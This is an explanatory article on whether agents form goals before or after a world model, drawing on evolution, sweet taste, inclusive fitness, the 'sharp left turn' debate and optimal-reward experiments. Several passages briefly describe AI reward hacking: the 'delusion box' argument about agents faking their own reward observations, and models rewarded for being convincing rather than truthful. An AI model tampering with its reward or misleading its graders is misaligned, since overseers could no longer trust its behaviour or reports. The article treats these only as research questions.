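# Evolution and human development as cases of goals formed before or after a world model

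## What it means for goals or knowledge to come first

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is a person, animal or machine that acts to bring something about. An agent needs goals and some knowledge of how its surroundings work, and either can come first. A newborn mammal is close to the goals-first case, since hunger and cold move it to act before it knows what anything is. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, is close to the knowledge-first case, since it learns a great deal about the world from text before its developers train it to behave in any particular way. AI researchers who study whether the order affects an agent's eventual goals have often turned to biology, because animals and children are the best-studied cases of capable agents acquiring goals.

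### A program and a language model

Take first a computer program whose designer gives it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. The program then has to act in surroundings it knows little or nothing about. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out the standard mathematics. Call everything the agent has done and observed so far its history, h. The value of a history is

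v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) · v(h, a, o)

where u is the utility function and w is a weight that shrinks for events further in the future. The rest of the formula looks ahead. For each action a that it could take next, the agent averages the value of the histories that might follow, weighting each possible observation o by its estimated probability ρ, and it picks the action with the highest average. Learning improves the estimates in ρ, because a longer history rules out more wrong guesses about the surroundings. Learning leaves u alone. The designer has to write u down at the first time step, before the agent has observed anything.

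The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined as an ideal. No computer can run it exactly, so it serves as a limiting case. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how AIXI learns by considering every program that could be generating its observations and dropping each one that stops fitting them. Its goal comes before this learning, because its designer has already settled that it will maximise the number arriving on its reward channel. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, AIXI begins uncertain both about how its environment works and about what earns reward there, so it still has to learn what causes that number.

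The second agent is the language model. Its developers begin by pretraining it on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For text, the task is to predict what comes next in a document, and doing this well takes a lot of knowledge, including knowledge of people's aims. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a freshly pretrained model continuing a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David has been quietly seeking the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce this, the model needs some representation of what Linda and David each want, but it does not follow that the model wants anything of the kind itself.

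Developers then adjust the model's behaviour in post-training, using further examples and rewards for good answers. Marks and colleagues think that this step mostly picks out and refines one of the many characters the model can already portray, a helpful Assistant, and they leave open whether it also produces goals outside that character. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, reshapes attempts a model already makes. It cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes, so the earlier stage limits the later one.

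These two agents are ideal types of *goal-first learning*, where the goals or reward signals are in place before the agent has most of its concepts, and *world-model-first learning*, where the agent has rich concepts before training gives it stable goals. Real systems can combine features of both. Hibbard allows his program to start with a temporary utility function that rewards learning about its environment and switch to its permanent one later. On the world-model-first side, leading developers now insert a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). In that work, training on 500 billion extra tokens (words or pieces of words) raised one model's score on a software-repair test from 60.7 to 64.5 after identical fine-tuning. This is evidence that, at least for skill, the results of later training depend on what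 came before. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the way pretraining text discusses AI systems also affects how the finished model behaves.

### The terms

A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent represents and steers towards. A commuter who finds the usual road closed and takes another street to the station has a goal, but a stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill does not. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) turns this into a test for trained networks. A system can produce a result very reliably and still fail the test, because it must represent outcomes that it could influence, represent which courses of action would lead to which outcomes, and consistently use both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about the outcomes it favours.

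A *world model* is an agent's learned or built-in representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions. For example, a cook uses one when she knows, without trying it, that milk left on a high flame will boil over.

*Reward* is a signal that strengthens the behaviour that led to it. In a computer it is a number, and in an animal it is activity in certain brain circuits. *Primary reward* is reward whose circuit is specified by the genome, so the signal needs no earlier learning. The usual example is sugar on a newborn's tongue. *Learned value* is the worth an agent assigns to things through experience, including things that only predict a primary reward, such as the tune of an ice-cream van. Its formal counterpart in reinforcement learning is the value function, which estimates the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation onwards.

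A *proxy* is something that went along with what mattered under the conditions of selection or training, and that is easier to detect. A shopper who chooses melons by their smell is using a proxy for ripeness, which a grocer could exploit by adding scent to unripe melons. *Binding* happens when a drive, a reward or a goal becomes attached to a particular learned object or concept. A hungry small child will eat almost any food, but some years later the same hunger may become a desire for the dumplings that one grandmother makes.

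Some of the literature defines goals in terms of reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising an expected total of reward. This may well be an accurate description of a wide range of agents, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which one can express a set of preferences as a sum of rewards. But it leaves open what a given animal represents and steers towards, and the distinction between reward and goal matters for that question.

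An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a picture of the brain proposed by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety. In this picture, most of the brain, including the cortex (the folded outer layer), learns during the animal's life and builds the world model. The hypothalamus and the brainstem, smaller structures deep in the brain, are mostly innate. They run reflexes and send out the reward signals that shape what the rest learns. According to the essay, Byrnes's more detailed proposals are far from proven, but the broad split between a part that learns and a part that supplies built-in signals is a useful first approximation.

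### Criterion, reward and goal in the case of sweet fruit

Explanations of why animals do things often confuse the selection criterion, the reward signal and the goal. The *selection criterion* is whatever determines which variants spread or which ones someone keeps. The thing under selection need not represent the criterion. A sieve sorts gravel by size, but the pebbles have no concept of size. In biology the criterion is, roughly, *inclusive fitness*, an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, counting effects on relatives in proportion to how closely they are related. The *reward signal* operates inside one individual, and the *goal* is what that individual comes to want.

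Eating sweet fruit involves all of them. In the past, sweetness was a good sign of safe, quick energy, and animals that sought it out did better. According to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (Armitage, Iatridi et al., 2025), humans inherit a liking for sweetness. Newborns respond to sweet tastes with positive facial expressions and sucking, and researchers generally think this liking draws children towards breast milk and fruit while they are growing. An adult may want the apricots from one particular market stall in June, a preference that isn't built into the taste receptors.

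A behavior can earn the reward without serving the criterion. A West African plant, *Pentadiplandra brazzeana*, makes a protein called brazzein, which *Brazzein, a new high-potency thermostable sweet protein from Pentadiplandra brazzeana B* (1994) reported to be 500 to 2,000 times sweeter than sucrose, depending on the strength of the sugar solution used for comparison. It supplies very little energy. In *Potential arms race in the coevolution of primates and angiosperms*, Guevara, Veilleux and colleagues (2016) examined the gene for one part of the sweet receptor in 57 primates and other mammals, at the two positions that determine whether an animal can taste brazzein. Most African and Asian monkeys and apes have the version that lets them taste it. Many African primates therefore probably eat the fruit and spread the plant's seeds while getting almost no calories. This conclusion relies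 on inferring taste from genes, and how much the behavior reduces the primates' number of surviving offspring, if at all, is unknown.

Western gorillas are the exception. They have changes at both positions, and although they eat a lot of fruit, no one has observed them eating this one. Guevara and colleagues propose that the gorilla mutations are a counter-adaptation to a false signal. This is plausible, but their statistical tests found no sign of positive selection on the gene in the gorilla lineage, which would have been the strongest evidence for it.

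Reward and goal can also differ, which is easiest to see in people. Armitage and colleagues mention that a person can come to dislike a food by falling ill after eating it or by thinking about what eating it would do. The illness case is ambiguous because the taste itself may become unpleasant, in which case the reward has changed along with the want. A clearer example is someone with diabetes who turns down a dessert that would still taste wonderful.

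Even the liking for sweetness, a primary reward, varies more between people than the word "innate" suggests. Studies in Europe, North America and Asia have found that some people like a drink more the sweeter it gets, some like moderate sweetness best, and some like a drink less the sweeter it gets. Armitage and colleagues review earlier family and twin studies that attributed about 41 to 49 per cent of the variation in liking for a strong sugar solution to genetic differences.

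### Three speeds of change

Natural selection changes which genes are common across generations, but individuals learn nothing from it. They learn within their own lifetimes, sometimes within a single meal. This difference in timescale helps explain why animals have a large set of rewards for things like food, warmth and play. If an animal were rewarded only for surviving or reproducing, according to the Asterisk essay, the signal would arrive far too late to teach it anything.

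Culture changes at a speed between those two. People pass on techniques and tastes to others who are not their descendants, quickly enough to remake an environment within a few generations and durably enough to outlast any one life. Cheap sweetened food, for example, is a cultural product. Armitage and colleagues note that since most of the world no longer faces the old risk of scarcity, a strong liking for sweetness may not serve people as well as it once did. The recommended limit on free sugars is also a cultural product, though fewer than one child in ten in the United Kingdom keeps to it. Sugar refining and dietary guidelines have changed both what triggers an old reward and what many people want to do about it, without the need for genetic change.

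### Why the order might matter

A goal that is in place early can refer only to what the agent, or its maker, could pick out at the time. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an example of the problem this can cause. An agent knows classical physics, and its programmer gives it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics. Its new model may contain no atoms, or none with clear boundaries, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything definite. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the agent's inventory of what exists.

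One solution is to define the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same however much its model of the world changes. AIXI works this way, and animals partly do too, but the input is only a proxy for what the designer cared about in the world. Hibbard recounts an argument by Ring and Orseau that such agents would use a "delusion box", which alters their own observations to show perfect reward, if they had access to one. Brazzein, a plant protein that tastes sweet but provides little energy, is a mild natural example of a similar effect.

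Another option is to translate the old goal into the new model. De Blanc tried this on a toy case in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to be at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five squares. An algorithm that looked for the closest match between the two models put the goal on the right-hand square of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would be unworkable for large models.

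Hibbard proposes putting a description in the utility function, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and having the agent search its learned model for something that fits. The search may fail, and Hibbard concedes that a designer who knows nothing in advance about the environment cannot write such a description. The same difficulty arises for genomes, because the learned parts of a brain fill in only with experience and no gene can specify beforehand which neurons will come to stand for "friend". The *access problem* is this difficulty of attaching reward to a concept when no one can know in advance where a learning system will represent it.

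When a goal is fixed late, the concepts are already there and training has only to connect one of them to behaviour. It is uncertain which one, because several concepts usually fit the same rewards. Ngo and colleagues stress that a model can understand its developers' aims without adopting them. If human graders sometimes reward answers because of their own false beliefs, for example, being convincing predicts reward better than being truthful. Ngo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Langosco and others in which a program earned reward for opening boxes, each of which used up a key. Boxes always outnumbered keys during training, so it helped to collect every key. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the program kept collecting keys it had no use for. The program had acquired its concepts and aims together, so the result is evidence that goals can attach to the wrong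 concept, but not evidence about the effect of order.

The claim about order is a hypothesis. If it is right, agents whose goals form before their world model should depend on simple cues and be fooled by imitations of them, while agents whose goals form afterwards should pursue abstract things and go wrong by pursuing a closely related abstraction. Evidence against it would include an animal whose innate drive reliably leads it to pursue something abstract, or a knowledgeable model whose training leaves it attached to a surface feature. Some writers on AI safety also expect a model that understands its developers' aims before it has strong goals of its own to adopt those aims. Evidence about order alone could not support this stronger prediction.

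Comparing a baby with a language model cannot settle the question, because the two differ in almost every other respect as well. A better test would use fairly similar learners and vary how much they know when a drive or training signal begins to affect them. Different animals come close to providing this comparison. Many insects act on built-in cues with very little learning. A duckling learns what to follow soon after hatching, and a rat can know where to find salt before its body has ever lacked salt.

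## Fitness as a criterion that organisms could not represent

Insects, ducklings and rats all inherit their first drives, and natural selection shaped that inheritance. Selection acts on differences in *fitness*. In its simplest form, the fitness of a trait is the average number of surviving offspring its carriers leave. Suppose breeding moths with light wings have 300 offspring each, and one in a hundred survives to breed. The fitness of light wings is then 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene for darker wings that lifts survival to 1.33 in a hundred, because birds overlook dark moths on sooty bark, raises fitness to about 4. Starting from ten moths of each kind, the dark ones would make up nearly 90 per cent of the population after seven generations. Fitness here is an average over all moths with the same wing colour, so a particular dark moth may still be eaten by a bat before it breeds.

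### Help for relatives

Counting offspring in this way misses the help that animals give their relatives. A bird that brings food to its sister's nest has less for its own. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for such help spreads. It does so when

rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the relative raises thanks to the help, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8.

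Suppose a bird could raise three chicks if it kept to its own nest. If it spends part of the season feeding its sister's brood, it raises two, and the sister raises three more than she otherwise would. Then C is 1 and rB is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, so the gene for helping spreads. If the bird helped a cousin instead, rB would be only 0.375 and the gene would decline. Inclusive fitness is the same calculation made for an individual. The helpful bird scores 2 for its own chicks and 1.5 for its sister's three extra ones, or 3.5, against 3 for a bird that raised only its own chicks.

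Relatedness is a less obvious concept than it seems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that a chimpanzee shares about 95 per cent of a person's genes, yet a sister counts as only one-half related. The one-half figure counts only the gene variants on which members of a species differ. A gene that everybody carries cannot become more or less common when one person has more children than another, so it is not counted.

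### A variant at one per cent

Getting from fitness to change in a population takes one line of arithmetic. Let p be the share of a population that carries some variant, and let carriers leave 5 per cent more offspring than everyone else. For simplicity, suppose that each offspring has one parent and takes after it. The share in the next generation is

p′ = 1.05p / (1.05p + (1 − p))

Starting from 1 per cent, this gives about 1.05 per cent after one generation. The odds, p/(1 − p), are easier to follow because each generation multiplies them by exactly 1.05. The odds are 1 to 99 at 1 per cent and even at one half, so the variant reaches half the population after n generations, where 1.05ⁿ = 99. That makes n = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94. The variant takes roughly 50 generations to reach a tenth of the population and 188 to reach 99 per cent. For people, at 25 years to a generation, reaching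 half would take about 2,350 years.

The calculation uses only a starting share and a ratio of offspring, not what the organism knows or wants. The variant would spread at the same speed whether its 5 per cent advantage came from thicker fur, a stronger liking for fat or a deliberate plan to have a large family. In real populations, luck also affects whether a variant spreads, and it matters most while the variant is rare. A variant with the same 5 per cent advantage that starts in a single individual dies out about nine times in ten.

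### Carrying out adaptations

By the late 1980s, many researchers described animals and people as if they did this sum themselves. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that a single rule, such as maximising the number of offspring one rears to maturity, might underlie the variety of social life. The biologist Austin Hughes wrote that people can assess their social surroundings, work out which behaviour would maximise their inclusive fitness, and adopt it. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) objected in *The Past Explains the Present* that this view confuses a process with its products.

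In their account, past selection built *adaptations*, inherited mechanisms that solved some recurring problem for an organism's ancestors. The organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits", with its present circumstances as inputs. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiata*, for example, typically starts life as a female and becomes male only when it is the largest fish in its group. The adaptation is the rule "change if you are the largest, otherwise stay as you are". To follow it, the fish needs some way of registering relative size, but it does not need any idea of why being a large male helps it reproduce.

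The two views predict different things when circumstances change. Tooby and Cosmides describe a mechanism, named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, that uses close contact in the first years of life as a cue of kinship and lowers later sexual interest. Inbreeding reduces fitness, and for most of human history the children one grew up beside were usually relatives. On Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements), unrelated children spent those years together in small groups, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. If people maximise fitness, these young adults should have benefited from ruling out healthy, available, unrelated partners, but no such benefit is needed if they were carrying out an adaptation. Tooby and Cosmides call the mechanism only "putatively" universal, so the kibbutz case illustrates their argument rather than proving it.

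They also explain why no organism could use fitness to guide its actions as it acts. Fitness is a long-run average, measured relative to the alternatives. They imagine an infant's body "deciding" to spend 12 rather than 14 per cent of its energy on immune defence at the age of six months. The infant cannot observe how this will affect its reproduction at 42, and it cannot compare itself with other possible bodies and their results. Hamilton's rule has the same problem, because it gives the logic of sharing without a procedure for it. A woman dividing meat with her sister has to guess what each portion is worth to each of them, and she may learn that she guessed wrong only when her sister turns out to be ill and emaciated. Tooby and Cosmides suggest, more speculatively, that guilt evolved partly to revise such guesses.

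People can plan, and Tooby and Cosmides accept that planning is an adaptation too. But planners need goals they can recognise when they reach them, such as a good meal or a lover's attention. Those goals derive from proxies for fitness in ancestral environments, and people can pursue them without caring whether they still promote fitness.

The pair go further and hold that an all-purpose fitness maximiser is impossible in principle. Every decision rule relies on cues, and a cue that goes with one outcome in one environment can go with the opposite outcome in another, as growing up together did on the kibbutz. A rule that had to work in every possible environment could therefore not rely on any cue, and would end up deciding at random. This seems right, but a real organism has to cope only with the fairly orderly world it lives in, and Yudkowsky thinks a pure fitness maximiser is possible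 in principle under that condition. A creature born with the belief that fatty food usually helps reproduction, and able to drop the belief when it stopped being true, could eat, court and raise children purely as a means of spreading its genes. Yudkowsky and the pair agree that natural selection never produced such a creature.

### A concept that nobody had

Part of Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody had a concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, or an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

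Selection can only act on genetic variants that exist and that affect reproduction. For it to attach desire to a concept, some individuals must first form the concept. A variant must then make those individuals want what the concept describes, and its carriers must leave more offspring than others. Before anyone had the concept of inclusive fitness, a mutation that would have made its carriers want it once they understood it would have spread no better than a mutation with no effect.

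The concept of inclusive fitness would have been little use to our ancestors without knowledge of what causes reproductive success. Biologists have only in recent decades begun to understand such causes as reciprocal altruism (helping those who will later help you) and costly signalling (displays that others can trust because they are hard to fake). Yudkowsky expects that an agent who tried to maximise inclusive fitness without this knowledge would do badly. An ancestor who ate, loved and took offence for ordinary reasons would probably have left more children. Brains had also been learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. When that ability appeared, using it to pursue the existing rewards was a much smaller change than rebuilding the system around a new aim.

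One can object that earlier people had ideas close to inclusive fitness. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, asks in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) what else drove the old nobility's concern with bloodlines and legacies, and mentions the ancient injunction to be fruitful and multiply. Selection could well have attached desire to "my descendants" or "my family's standing", and many people do want these things. But these aims differ from inclusive fitness in some cases. An adopted heir can carry on a family without sharing its genes, and a child conceived through anonymous sperm donation carries the donor's genes but does not inherit his name or his family's standing.

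Nobody is born wanting inclusive fitness as such because people lacked the concept while their desires were evolving. Selection might not have made people want it even if they had always had the concept, because being able to define fitness doesn't make it easier to observe. There has also been too little time to find out, since Hamilton published his rule only two or three generations ago, and a variant with a 5 per cent advantage needs 94 generations to spread from 1 per cent of people to half.

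### Whether evolution optimised humans for fitness

A common argument in AI safety writing combines the premises that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness and that humans nevertheless do not pursue it. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute, lists posts by Nate Soares, Kaj Sotala, Cannell and others from 2022 onwards. Both premises are claims about biology and can be tested as such, whatever the posts conclude about machines.

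Sotala rejects the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness. In his view, selection acts on traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. His main example is a breeder who prefers moths with pale wings. The breeder starts with 100 moths, of which 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light variant's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. The breeder is optimising the moths for pale wings rather than for fitness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly that preference acted. A preference for dark wings or crooked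 antennae would also have produced fitness figures.

Natural selection also changes direction. Most peppered moths in England were pale until soot blackened the cities. Dark moths then did better, and the pale ones returned when the air cleared. Sotala adds that selection can lower the average fitness of a population. For example, a bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water and light. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, and each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

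*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013), a theoretical paper, lends him some support. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each one. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

A commenter on Sotala's essay agrees that fitness is not a fixed target and that the moth breeder was selecting for colour, but argues that causation runs the other way in the wild. The breeder's choice of colour determines which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild the state of the tree trunks determines which moths reproduce, and the common colour follows from that. Wild moths became darker when dark moths survived better and paler when pale ones did, so survival and reproduction describe what stayed constant better than any colour does. Another commenter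 makes a similar point about fur. One could say that selection favoured long coats in cold periods and short coats in warm ones, or that it always favoured the conditional trait "long if cold, short if warm". Animals can evolve this conditional trait. A rule that covered every circumstance in this way would amount to maximising fitness, but no brain or genome could hold it.

The reply shows that natural selection has a consistent direction, which a breeder with changing tastes would lack. But Sotala is right that nothing received this direction as an instruction. A breeder selecting for pale moths has an idea of the intended result, while soot and birds do not. So "evolution optimised humans for fitness" is acceptable shorthand for "at each point, variants that raised their carriers' inclusive fitness tended to spread". It becomes misleading when a reader takes it to mean that selection tried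 to make human minds pursue fitness and failed.

Sotala agrees with his critics that a drive produced by selection keeps operating whether or not it still has the effects that made it spread. He disputes the bolder claim that modern human behaviour has become completely detached from what selection favoured. Selection favoured people who cared for their children, and people still care for their children.

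### Whether people pursue fitness

Contraception is usually the first evidence given that people do not pursue fitness. Many people who could afford to raise a child have sex while taking care not to conceive. Contraception also has a long history. Cannell estimates that forerunners of the condom are at least 5,000 years old and thinks that people have probably always known some herbal methods.

Women worldwide had about five children each on average in the early 1960s. By the early 2020s the average was around 2.3, not far above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population level, and many rich countries were well below that level. Poverty does not explain the pattern. Tooby and Cosmides noted in 1990 that prosperous people in industrial countries were having far fewer children than they could, and fewer than many poorer families in the same societies. They compared these people with the Hutterites,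 a religious group of communal farmers in North America, who then averaged more than ten children per family. The Hutterites had kept this up for years by simple means, and hardly anyone outside the group had shown interest in copying them.

Sperm donation gives a cleaner test because it separates the spread of genes from sex, parenthood and family life. A man with two children could have several times as many genetic children with a few hours' effort. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written debate with Cannell, the pseudonymous TekhneMakre points out that men are rarely very interested in donating. Sperm banks reject many applicants, and clinics or laws often limit how many families one donor may help, so the low number of donors does not by itself prove that men lack the desire. But if men in general wanted copies of their genes, sperm banks would be overwhelmed with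 applicants and there would be a political movement against the limits.

Cannell answers that some men do go to great lengths to donate sperm, accepting little or no payment and in a few cases breaking the law. TekhneMakre concedes that prolific donors probably count as people who pursue fitness, as do some women who choose to have a dozen children, but says there are very few such people. Even their motives are uncertain, since a man may enjoy the thought of having many children without caring about gene frequencies.

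At least in the past, richer or higher-ranking men tended to have more children in societies like those of the Yomut herders of Iran, the Kipsigis of Kenya and the islanders of Ifaluk in the Pacific, where anthropologists have studied reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides valued the data, though they disagreed with how some of the anthropologists interpreted them. A desire for status would then have promoted fitness for a very long time without people having to think about descendants. Cannell gives Elon Musk, who has many children, as a modern example. TekhneMakre agrees that prolific kings and magnates suggest that something in people keeps track of offspring, but observes that Musk could have far more children if offspring were the aim.

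Tooby and Cosmides thought a hypothesis from the anthropologists Paul Turke and Patricia Draper was a promising explanation for why prosperous people now have fewer children. In ancestral conditions, the number of kin living nearby was a good guide to whether a mother could support another child. A well-paid woman who lives far from her relatives may therefore feel less able to support one than a woman with little money who lives among many relatives. If so, the mechanism works as it always did, but the cue it relies on is no longer a good guide.

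In Sotala's related account, people have always weighed children against other things, and the weight depends on how they live. Foragers, who have to carry their infants and feed their children well into their teens, have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, have large ones. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, fieldworkers recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. On this view, sex did not automatically lead to surviving children even before contraception, since a newborn dies without years of deliberate care. Many people also want children for their own sake. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

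The forager evidence is weaker support than it seems for the idea that limiting births today serves fitness. A mother who can carry only one child while travelling may raise more children to adulthood by having fewer, in which case limiting births serves her fitness. Prosperous couples today don't have this constraint. Tooby and Cosmides draw the same distinction, saying that people now use contraception to forgo reproduction rather than to allocate it well.

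Some participants in the debate expect selection to reverse the fall in birth rates, since people who want children for their own sake will leave more descendants than people who only want sex. But even if a heritable desire for children gave its carriers 50 per cent more of them, which is an enormous advantage, the trait would need about 11 generations, or nearly three centuries, to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. Birth rates halved in two or three generations, so the fall must be mostly a response of existing minds to new conditions. Culture may change those conditions again long before selection has much effect.

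### Counting people or asking what they aim at

Cannell thinks that listing individual failures misses the point. He scores the success of a typical great ape species at 1 and that of humans at more than 10,000. The arithmetic is sound, since there are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand of any other great ape. He regards individual failure as a normal part of selection, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce. He would count it as a real failure if a species became so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out, and the fossil record has no evidence of an earlier species that did so.

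The size of the human population does show whether the evolution of human intelligence has led to many or few copies of human genes. So far it has led to a great many, though someone who had heard only about condoms might expect the population to be collapsing. Whether humans have gone extinct is a weaker test, because humans are the only species known to have developed advanced technology. Also, as Cannell acknowledges, people could not be here to ask the question if their ancestors had died out.

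We cannot tell what people want from the size of the human population. It grew from five million to five billion in ten thousand years, and Tooby and Cosmides argued that better food production and public health account for most or all of that growth. Gains on that scale, they argued, would hide the effects of nearly every other behaviour, so most human mechanisms could have been misfiring the whole time. One of Cannell's commenters proposes total body mass as a measure of evolutionary success. Cattle beat humans by that measure because people breed them for food, which is no evidence that cows have aims well suited to spreading their genes.

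TekhneMakre further objects that selection acts mostly on how common a variant becomes relative to its rivals within a species, not on the size of the species. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5 per cent more offspring, but each copy in circulation slightly lowers the reproduction of everyone, carriers and non-carriers alike. Suppose also that the population would otherwise hold steady, and that the loss reaches 20 per cent when every member carries the gene. The loss falls equally on both groups, so it cancels out of the formula for p′, and the gene still goes from 1 per cent to half in 94 generations. Once everyone carries it, each generation is 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times the size of the last, and the species shrinks towards extinction.

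Cannell replies that selection also operates between groups and species, which tends to limit the spread of such genes. He adds that in any case humans score highly on every reasonable measure. This is not so clear if the measure is relative frequency within the species. The people with the most freedom to choose how many children to have often choose few, and their genes become less common relative to those of people who have more.

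The alternative measure compares what individuals do with what they could do if they were trying to spread their genes. It bears directly on people's goals, and by this measure most people clearly have other goals. Cannell objects that selection does not distinguish an animal that dies young from one that declines to breed. That is true of selection, but someone studying the animal's goals needs to know why it failed to reproduce.

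This measure is also limited because it doesn't show how well human desires served fitness in the past, when few people could separate sex from pregnancy. It also depends on guesses about what people could have done, and similar guesses about most animals are hard to check. TekhneMakre offers personal feelings as further evidence, such as revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up only of copies of oneself. Many readers will share this feeling, but a small group of people who write about AI doesn't represent the species well.

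By the end of the exchange with Cannell, TekhneMakre no longer claimed that humans are misaligned with evolution in the way an employee might be misaligned with an employer, because evolution does not plan and has no preferences about the long-run future. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" instead, for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a capable agent that pursues another. The term does not require evolution to have wanted anything. Cannell did not accept the change and continued to describe evolution as an optimiser whose utility function is fitness.

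## Why selection builds in rewards for proxies

Simulations since 2009 suggest that, for most learners, enjoying only food, warmth and play would lead to more descendants than being rewarded for each surviving descendant, even if a brain could register them. Descendants arrive too late to teach an animal much, but this delay is only part of the reason.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward signal would lead a learning agent to the highest fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set the question out more fully in 2010. Their answer is a formula for the best reward function, r*:

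r* = the r in R that maximises 𝔼ₑ 𝔼ₕ [F(h)], where e ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩

A is the learning agent, with everything about it fixed except what it finds rewarding. A candidate reward function, r, turns what the agent senses in its surroundings or its own body into a number at each moment. R is the set of all reward functions that this kind of agent could have. P gives the probability of being born into each possible environment, and e is one environment drawn from P. ⟨A(r), e⟩ represents the lives the agent might lead in e with r as its reward function. Many lives are possible because chance plays a part, and h is the history of one of them. F gives each whole history a fitness score, such as the number of offspring. The two 𝔼 signs are averages, one over environments and one over lives.

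A brute-force search for r* would put agents with one rule into many environments, let them live out their lives, and average their offspring counts. It would repeat this for every other rule and keep the one with the highest average. The agents never see F and learn only from r.

If R includes a reward for fitness itself, such as a rule that gives 1 at each birth and 0 the rest of the time, then r* does at least as well on average, because r* is defined as the reward in R with the highest average score. This doesn't determine how large the advantage is, and the fitness reward can still do better in a particular environment. The comparison also favors the fitness reward by including it in R, since no real organism could have carried it.

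The formula contains one search inside another. Over generations, selection searches for a good reward rule, and within each life the agent searches for good behaviour under that rule. Singh and colleagues expected the rule to capture what stays the same across environments, and learned value to capture what is particular to the individual's own environment.

### Two boxes on a grid

Their main test takes place on a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps in them. Two of the four corners hold a box. Which two varies between environments, giving six possible layouts, but the boxes stay put throughout an agent's life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat. The box is then fully open and the food is gone. An open box has a one in ten chance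 of closing at each step, after which it holds food again. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent full for one step.

The agent learns by keeping a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation and correcting the entries. It usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward rules, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box, but not on where the agent was. In one version of the experiment, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

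For each version, the table lists the best rule beside the best fitness reward. A fitness reward is a rule that assigns one number to having just eaten and another to everything else.

| Situation | Food throughout: best rule | Food throughout: fitness reward | Food in second half: best rule | Food in second half: fitness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
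| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

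When food is available throughout, the best rule gives a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 just for having opened a box. When food is available only in the second half, the best rule gives −0.01 for opening a box and −0.05 at all other times when the agent is hungry. In both cases, opening a box is more rewarding in itself than anything else a hungry agent can do, although it adds nothing to fitness unless a meal follows.

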